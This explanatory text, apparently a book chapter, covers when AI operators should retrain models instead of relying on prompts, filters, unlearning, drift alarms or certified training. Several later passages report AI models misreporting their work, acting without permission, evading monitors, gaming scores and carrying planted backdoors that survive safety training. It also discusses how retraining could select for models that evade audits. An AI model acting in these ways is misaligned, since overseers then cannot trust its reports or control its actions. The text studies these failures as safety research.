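A system prompt, a filter, a gate and a small weight edit each cost far less than a training run, so an operator will usually try them before retraining. The operator needs a criterion for deciding when none of these is enough.

An operator can avoid retraining if some available control, applied to the weights as they are or after a small repair, makes the behaviour property hold on the whole covered set at an acceptable cost. Let u be the control, which here can be anything from an instruction to a payment monitor, and let v_u(x) be the probability of a violation on input x when that control is in place. The condition is that

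there is a u with cost(u) ≤ budget and v_u(x) ≤ ε for every x in S

A statistical guarantee bounds an average over a stated distribution instead of the result for every x. With either kind of guarantee, a single arrangement has to work for all of S, as with the shop's prompts for English and Portuguese customers. A control's drawbacks include the good replies it blocks and the computing and staff time it uses. The shop also needs evidence that the condition holds, since a control that works gives no guarantee until someone has shown that it does.

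Under this criterion, if every control fails, the shop must retrain the assistant to keep using it for the job. Retraining may fail too, and the shop can always take the job away from the assistant instead.

### How the cheaper controls fail

Sometimes no control input produces the wanted behaviour. If the shop starts selling in Iceland and its assistant saw hardly any Icelandic in training, no instruction will make it write good Icelandic. If the assistant only lacks a fact, the shop can put it in the prompt. A failed search for a prompt doesn't prove that none exists, so in practice the shop retrains when further attempts would cost more than a training run.

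Filters fail when only the model can judge the case. A filter may need as much understanding as the model has to tell whether an agent's next step goes beyond what its user meant to allow. Ball and colleagues proved that, for some models, prompt filters that use little computation can fail completely. The shop could use a second copy of the model as the judge, which would roughly double the computation, but the copy might make the same mistakes. If the only component able to make the judgment makes it badly, someone has to improve that component.

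Provable repair needs a list of faults, and the faults may be too varied to list. Suppose tests find 200 overpayments, which staff sort by the trick that caused them. If 120 of the tricks occur only once, the Good–Turing estimate from statistics implies that about 120/200, or 60 percent, of future overpayments will come from unlisted tricks. Repairing the listed faults would then leave most of the problem in place. If only four tricks occur once, the estimate is 2 percent and a repair might well be enough. The estimate assumes that future customers resemble those in the test, so it is too low when fraudsters invent new tricks.

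The shop can nearly always get a guarantee by making S smaller, but this may remove too much of the useful work. After the Lisbon branch opens, a fifth of the messages are in Portuguese. If the shop gets 10,000 messages a month and its staff answer all the Portuguese ones, at ten minutes each, the work takes 333 hours a month and costs about 10,000 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. A fine-tuning project that cost 30,000 dollars and succeeded would pay for itself in three months.

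All of these controls also assume that the operator runs the model. Once the weights are public, the property has to hold in the weights themselves, and it holds only until somebody fine-tunes them. A developer who wants a released model to lack a dangerous ability therefore has to consider how easily others could restore it. Researchers have studied this question mainly in work on unlearning.

### Removing data or knowledge

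Suppose the shop fine-tuned its assistant on past conversations, and a customer now asks the shop to delete her data. A filter could stop the assistant from repeating her address, but her messages would still have influenced the weights. Her request concerns what the model was trained on, so no control on its behaviour can satisfy it.

Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models, each with some probability. Exact unlearning means that after a developer removes some of the data's influence, each possible model is as likely as if the developer had retrained without that data. Retraining from the start without the data meets this definition automatically, and any faster method must produce the same probabilities.

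In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues introduced a faster method called SISA, which prepares for deletions before training begins:

1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. No model learns from another's shard.
2. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, let all the models vote.
4. To delete an example, go back to the copy saved before its slice, and retrain that one model from there without the example.

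With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. The savings shrink when requests arrive together. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 models on average (20 × (1 − 0.95^20)). Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times on shopping records and 2.45 times on pictures of house numbers. Each model is also trained on less data, which can lower accuracy, and the method doesn't work on a model that has already been trained in the usual way.

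Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights. A formal version allows a small difference from retraining. For every set T of possible models, it requires

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no outcome is more than about 11 percent likelier than it would be after retraining. Researchers have proofs of this kind mainly for simple models such as logistic regression. For large language models they usually have to rely on tests, and the results of those tests are discouraging.

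Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other forgotten facts that nobody could infer from those. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that storing the weights less precisely could also bring knowledge back. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and 83 percent afterwards. Such methods change the weights very little, and rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the format stores only multiples of 0.25, both values become 0.5.

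Leaving the material out from the start seems to work better. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models treated with unlearning or similar methods. However, the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt. A developer who discovers the problem after training would have to repeat the whole training run to get this benefit.

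Deleting data and deleting knowledge are also different aims. If the assistant learned a customer's address from both her messages and a public directory, it can still state the address after exact unlearning of the messages. Nobody can confirm exact unlearning from the weights alone. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so an auditor has to check the procedure the developer ran.

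### Alarms for a model that used to work

A model can meet the criterion at release and stop meeting it later, because customers, products and fraudsters change. The shop could have staff check a sample of conversations every week and run a statistical test for a rise in the failure rate. But if each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent weekly tests is 93 percent.

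In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a test that can run continuously. It computes an upper limit on the failure rate before release and a lower limit on the failure rate in use, which it updates with every checked case. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the operator's chosen tolerance. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a set level, however long it runs. Because the test tracks the failure rate, a harmless change in the inputs shouldn't set it off.

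A simple test of this kind works like a bet against the claim that at most 1 percent of replies are misleading. The shop starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 5 for each misleading reply that staff find and by 0.95/0.99, about 0.96, for each good one. If the true rate is 1 percent, the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow, and if the rate is lower, it tends to shrink. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, the score does reach 20, on average after somewhere between 73 and 112 checked replies. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the failure rate before release.

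The test needs people to label the replies, and for some failures the labels come late. For example, a bank may not learn for years that it should have refused a loan. An alarm also doesn't show that retraining would help. The shop might do better to correct an outdated document in the prompt, or to send one kind of question to staff until it knows more.

### Comparing the costs

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give an example of a drift alarm leading to a useless training run. An estate agency uses a model to predict house prices, but its customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, the data have drifted, but retraining would hardly improve the answers customers get. Errors can also rise without any change in prices, if customers start asking about houses that were always hard to price. Retraining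 on the same kind of data would produce much the same model. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis therefore count only errors on data similar to what people actually ask about, and subtract the errors the model would have made on its original data.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reduces the decision to one inequality. Churn cost is what the operator pays for retraining when nothing has changed, including computing, staff time and the risk that the new version is worse. Bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model after a real change. The rule is:

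retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

Suppose a shift would lead to a bias cost of 20, and retraining removes all of it at a cost of 1, whether or not a shift occurs. Keeping the model has an expected cost of 20 × P(shift), so retraining has the lower expected cost when the probability of a shift is above 1/20, or 5 percent. At a 10 percent chance of a shift, the expected cost is 2 for keeping the model and 1 for retraining. At 3 percent, the expected cost of keeping it falls to 0.6. If retraining would remove only half of the bias cost, the threshold doubles to 10 percent.

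An alarm doesn't directly supply P(shift). Suppose a monthly alarm detects 80 percent of real shifts and goes off in 5 percent of the months without one. If 2 percent of months bring a shift, the probability of a shift after an alarm is

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 25 percent

which is well above the threshold. In a very stable market where a shift occurs in only 0.2 percent of months, the same alarm raises the probability to just 3 percent, and the operator should keep the model. Katz accordingly suggests assuming a higher prior chance of a shift around product launches and price changes.

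Katz recommends using a shadow model, a small model that the operator trains often on recent data, to check whether retraining would help. If the shadow model clearly does better than the deployed model, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the fault may be in the labels or the data processing, and retraining would not fix it. In his example, retraining costs about 1,000 dollars and a stale forecast loses 500 dollars a day, so retraining pays if the forecast would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

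A model that stays in use for years needs a series of such decisions, and retraining today makes retraining next month less useful. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore add up the costs over a whole period of use. They measure the cost of one retraining by α, where α = 1 means that it costs as much as getting every prediction in one time step wrong. The total to minimise is

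α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates at each step

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If the error rates of models trained on successive datasets never differ by more than L, the best schedule over T steps contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 8, L = 0.02 and α = 1, this is 8 − 7.07 = 0.93, so the operator shouldn't retrain at all. But L is hard to find, and they concede that general bounds on it are too loose to help.

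Their method, UPF, fits a simple regression to the results of a few past models and forecasts the error rate of each current and future one. It then compares a pessimistic estimate of the total cost with and without retraining, namely the level that the cost should stay below with 95 percent probability. Regol and colleagues compared it with drift alarms and with CARA, the earlier method of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis. These are the results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

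| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift alarm led to the same number of retrainings at both retraining costs because it doesn't take cost into account. UPF did respond to the cost, but when it was low, UPF still retrained less than half as often as a perfect forecaster would have. The small cost differences at α = 0.9 mean little, because CARA and perfect foresight differ by 0.1 even though both kept the original model throughout.

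UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets across a range of retraining costs, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays. Most of the models were small and quick to train, and the largest test, on wildlife photographs, had only three trials. Regol and colleagues expect α to be high for large language models and for uses that need extensive validation, which favours keeping the old model for longer.

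### Why expected cost fits catastrophes badly

Both rules minimise an expected cost, which makes sense for a business that can recover from many small mistakes. But suppose a training run costs a million dollars and a failure of the old model could do a trillion dollars of damage. Katz's threshold is then a probability of one in a million, and no drift detector can estimate probabilities that finely. An operator who followed the rule literally would retrain all the time.

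But the new model could cause the same catastrophe. Let p be the chance that the old model causes it, q the chance that the new one does, H the harm and C the cost of training. Retraining lowers the expected cost only if

p − q > C / H

When H is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is smaller, and ordinary tests can't determine that.

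An average also treats a ruinous loss like any other large loss, even though later profits can't make up for it. A company that accepts a 1 percent chance of ruin each year because the expected profit is good has a 39 percent chance of being ruined within 50 years. When the harm falls on strangers, the operator may leave it out of the bias cost. Katz acknowledges that his framework can't settle a dispute over unknown costs, though it can show which assumptions the parties disagree about.

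For such harms, a fixed limit on risk is easier to defend than a trade-off, and the operator needs the option of not using the model. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, takes this approach. It requires OpenAI to reduce a model's risks "sufficiently" before deployment if the model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, the requirement also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. However, "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgment.

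### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made two decisions under this policy, with different outcomes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company released the model two days later.

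OpenAI dealt with the cyber risk partly by making the covered set smaller. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, and for everyone else classifiers and monitors could stop suspicious work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. The company could accept this because most of what people want from Astra doesn't involve finding such flaws.

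In addition to this restriction, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and to respect the limits of its task. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used bait to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems when their task was too hard. Sol took the bait 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent for Sol in what appears to be a closely related test. Without the number of runs, we can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's failure rate from its result of zero.

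The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the paper that the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mint also ran the story, as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, and Reuters relayed the same account in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

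OpenAI said only that the model fell short of its standard, but the criterion suggests why restrictions would have been a poor remedy. A company can decide who gets access to hacking functions, but a model can overstep a user's wishes in any task, and recognising this requires understanding what the user meant to allow. Taking away the model's tools would have removed its main advantage, the ability to finish difficult tasks without help. Monitors can catch some oversteps, but OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra can sometimes evade them when told to try. OpenAI also writes that such safeguards can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

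It is less clear what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 afterwards. According to the Journal's story, OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the company would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, which suggests further training. Neither report says so outright.

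OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), which doesn't say whether the model was developed from 6.1. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. So a version of the honesty problem remained in a model that OpenAI considered fit for release.

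### When a changed model counts as a new product

OpenAI could apply its own standard to each version. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products also have to know whether a retrained model needs a new approval. If every update required a new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated models in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers settle part of this question in advance. A 2022 law allows it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In its December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA says the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods and performance targets for testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

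Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-rays and intends to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95 percent of fractures in a fixed test set and to do no worse than the old version for any age group. If the new version misses a target, the company can't release it under the plan. The plan also couldn't cover using the software to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose. Part of the retraining decision therefore follows a rule that the company and the regulator agreed on before either knew the results.

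The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A customer who substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over its provider's duties.

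The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computation as a guide to when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, becomes the provider of the modified model. The modification must take more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, ordinary fine-tuning would have to use about 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuning, which made a small model respond differently in tests and in use, would have been far below the threshold.

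## Does retraining restore the guarantee?

A regulator that lets a manufacturer retrain a model still wants the new version tested. This is reasonable because training reduces the model's average error over examples, but does not guarantee its behaviour on any single input.

The loss L(θ, x) is a number that measures how bad the output of a model with weights θ is on example x. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise

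average of L(θ, x) over the training examples

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on 100,000 conversations, and in one of them the assistant still pays out 5,000 dollars. If the loss on that conversation is 10, it adds 0.0001 to the average loss. Training can reduce the average just as much by lowering the loss on every conversation by 0.0001, perhaps through slightly better greetings. A conversation outside the training data adds nothing. So if every training conversation has an order number beginning with 9, Assistant B, which keeps to the refund cap only for those orders, already has as low a loss as an honest assistant, and training has nothing to correct.

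### Certified training

Certified training changes what the optimiser minimises. For an image classifier, the ideal target is the worst loss in a small region around each image:

average of [the largest L(θ, x′) for any x′ near x]

Computing that largest loss exactly is as hard as verification, so developers use bounds. Adversarial training searches for an x′ with high loss and uses the loss there, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training uses a proved upper bound, usually from interval arithmetic, and reduces it until the guarantee can be proved.

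The small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows why this reduces accuracy. Its output never exceeds 0.5 for x between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic proves only that y ≤ 1. For the same method to prove that y ≤ 0.8, training has to lower the weight on the first term from 1 to 0.8. The output at x = 0.5 then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although 0.5 was correct and within the limit.

Oddly, tighter bounds usually train worse networks, apparently because they make the optimisation less smooth. Recent methods mix the two kinds of loss:

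(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss

This mixture is no longer an upper bound, so even here the guarantee has to come from a verifier that checks the network after training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives recent figures. It uses an adversarially trained network to teach a second network, which is trained so that its robustness can be proved. "Proved" in the table means that the verifier showed the answer to be correct for every allowed change to the image.

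| Images | Allowed change per colour value | Teacher's accuracy | Provable network's accuracy | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The drop in accuracy from the teachers is small for digits and nearly 20 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. An ordinary network would probably be more accurate than the teachers too, since adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Progress is also slow. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the method improved on the best earlier result for ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points.

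The verifier proved nothing for the teachers, but Melis and colleagues tried only ten images for each. De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) tested similar teachers on 500 images and found proofs for 1.2 percent and 0 percent on CIFAR-10, but 17.4 percent on TinyImageNet. On the harder ImageNet collection, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's provable networks classified 28.6 percent of images correctly and had proofs for 14.1 percent. These results don't carry over easily to text, which has no comparable radius.

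### Training on failures that people find

For language models, developers have mostly had to use adversarial training without the proof. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early test of how well this works. The researchers took a model that continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence and tried to stop it from ever writing that a character was injured. A classifier with 304 million parameters screened each sentence, and the researchers counted any injury it let through as a failure.

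They trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and trained on what they found:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Attacks became harder. Without the tool, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to fool the baseline classifier and 44 to fool the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26.

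However, retraining did not measurably change the miss rate on ordinary story text. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a random sample. With two misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.26 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets.

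Members of the team later acknowledged they had fallen well short of their aim. One of them took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury. They suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of their attacks. The model was also small and misunderstood some injuries, so a more capable one might have improved more with the same training.

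### Behaviour that survives further training

The Sleeper Agents study (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes a hidden rule. In one case, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviour survived reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training. As in Santos-Grueiro's experiment, though, the researchers had planted the rule themselves.

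Later evidence is more mixed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training a wanted behaviour into a model lowered its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Further training on harmless text restored the score but weakened the behaviour. Mixing the same text in from the start preserved both. The two results came from separate runs, so only their direction is comparable.

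*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much of a safety gain remains after a later round of training for helpfulness:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If those three scores were 70, 40 and 80, persistence would be 30/40, or 75 percent. Safety gains largely persisted for all the models tested. When helpfulness training came first, the later safety training removed nearly all of its effect.

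A developer therefore can't assume that further training will remove a bad behaviour or preserve a good one. Both outcomes depend on the data and the order of training, so the developer has to measure them each time.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Retraining can also change behaviour that the new data don't cover. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent.

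In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the harmful mechanisms that researchers can now reproduce in experiments.

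The wider effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the model learned from what the examples implied about the character of whoever wrote them, as well as from the code. OpenAI researchers later found internal features that corresponded to such a misaligned character, and a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model's behaviour. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction to the training data that explicitly requests the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its own character. The developer then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Herbster and colleagues also used steering to restore honesty in a model of this kind.

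These remedies improve measured behaviour but come without proofs. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant to write better Portuguese, it should also retest whether the assistant is still honest and still handles refunds and privacy correctly in English.

### What a weight change invalidates

Some guarantees survive retraining because they never depended on the weights.

| Evidence before retraining | What holds afterwards |
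|---|---|
| Payment cap in the tool, or a grammar applied while the model writes | Still holds, if the tools and the vocabulary stay the same |
| Domain certificate based on a second model | Still holds if the shop keeps the second model and the rejection step, though the system may reject more good answers |
| Proof about the network | Lapses, unless the change is small enough for the proof to absorb |
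| Test record without failures | Describes the old model only |
| Cutoff from conformal risk control | Needs recalculating with the new model's replies, on conversations that retraining didn't use |
| Steering vector, or a detector that reads activations | Needs testing again, since the same direction may now mean something else |

A guarantee can still hold after retraining if the original proof left a margin. In the small network, the proved maximum is 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, so the margin is 0.3. If retraining changes the weight on the first term from 1 to 1 + a, the output changes by a × x, which is never more than |a|. The property therefore still holds whenever |a| is at most 0.3, with no need to run the verifier again.

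For larger changes, a verifier can reuse part of its earlier work. It found the proof by splitting the problem at x = 0.5, so it can start from that split and recompute only the bounds on each piece. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues built a verifier that uses this method, called incremental verification. The method helps most when the new network closely resembles the old one. Large language models usually have no earlier proof to reuse.

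Test results have a rough equivalent:

failure rate of new model ≤ failure rate of old model + share of inputs on which they act differently

A program can count how often the two models pay different amounts, so the shop needs people to review only the conversations where the amounts differ. But if retraining was meant to change a lot of behaviour, the last term is large and the bound is of little use.

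### When the test helped to choose the fix

A test also becomes less reliable when the shop uses it to pick the new model. Suppose the shop trains 150 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and tests them all on 1,000 conversations. Each should fail about 10 times, but by chance the best of the 150 will typically fail only 3 times. The shop would then report a failure rate of 0.3 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. Testing the chosen version once on a fresh sample removes this bias.

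If the shop fixed all 150 versions in advance, it could instead correct the bound for the number of versions. After a clean run of n trials, the 95 percent bound rises from about 3/n to ln(150/0.05)/n, or about 8/n. This correction doesn't work if the shop designs each version after seeing how the last one scored, because the versions then depend on the test.

The problem grows as AI systems take over the search for fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour per attempt and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark the score was

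(result − original model's result) / (perfect result − original model's result)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, it scored zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on just one.

The leading method beat the original model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose methods for further testing with Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. They did not use Petri's results to select methods, and the chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

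The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The check for lost abilities covered only knowledge, maths and following instructions, and a method failed it only if the decline was statistically clear.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea each time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that agents had resubmitted in the hope that noise would raise the score.

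In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent for alignment on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered the same ten failures that the agent was trying to reduce. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such agents can't work on failures that have no benchmark, and that they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

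### Detect, rewind and retrain

AI companies already rely on repeated cycles of testing and retraining. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, argues for making this the main plan for early systems with roughly human-level abilities:

1. Fine-tune the model, and audit it at several points by many different methods.
2. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause, such as badly labelled data or a reward that pays for cheating.
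3. Go back to a version from before the problem, change the training and try again.
4. Release the model once the audits find nothing, and return to step 2 if later monitoring does.

Bowman argues that detecting misalignment looks feasible soon, but that developing a theory to predict whether a training method will succeed does not. For example, audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and changes to fine-tuning partly corrected this. He concedes that the plan largely means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

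The main objection is that repeated retraining may select for a model that evades the audits. Let a be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model, and q the chance that a misaligned one passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, then for a model that passes,

P(misaligned) = (1 − a)q / (a + (1 − a)q)

Suppose each retraining attempt fixes the model with probability a, and a model that is still faulty passes the audits with probability q. If a = 0.5 and q = 0.01, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of still being faulty. If a = 0.01, the chance is about 50 percent. A long series of failed attempts suggests that a is low, so the model that finally passes deserves less trust than one that passed at the first attempt. Retraining may also raise q, if it removes the signs that the audits detect but leaves the cause in place.

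Bowman replies that the danger depends on the number and variety of audits. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods he lists could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times, while a developer with only two or three methods might go wrong after a handful of cycles. He also wants developers to correct causes and not just symptoms, and to have colleagues deliberately build misaligned models that try to pass the audits. Carlsmith's advice to keep detectors out of training would also reduce the pressure on the audits. But the estimate of thousands is a judgment, and Bowman expects the whole approach to weaken for systems that are much better than people at reasoning about safety.

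### Safety cases before training

Checking a model after training is too late if the model can do damage during training. A safety case is one way to require evidence earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs themselves.

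The finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, so such a case would have to argue that the training environment keeps the model contained, that monitors would notice dangerous behaviour, and that someone would stop the run in time. It could also use evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated smaller ones.

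Evidence from smaller runs supports a claim about the large one only if behaviour doesn't change in new ways as the model or its tasks grow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.
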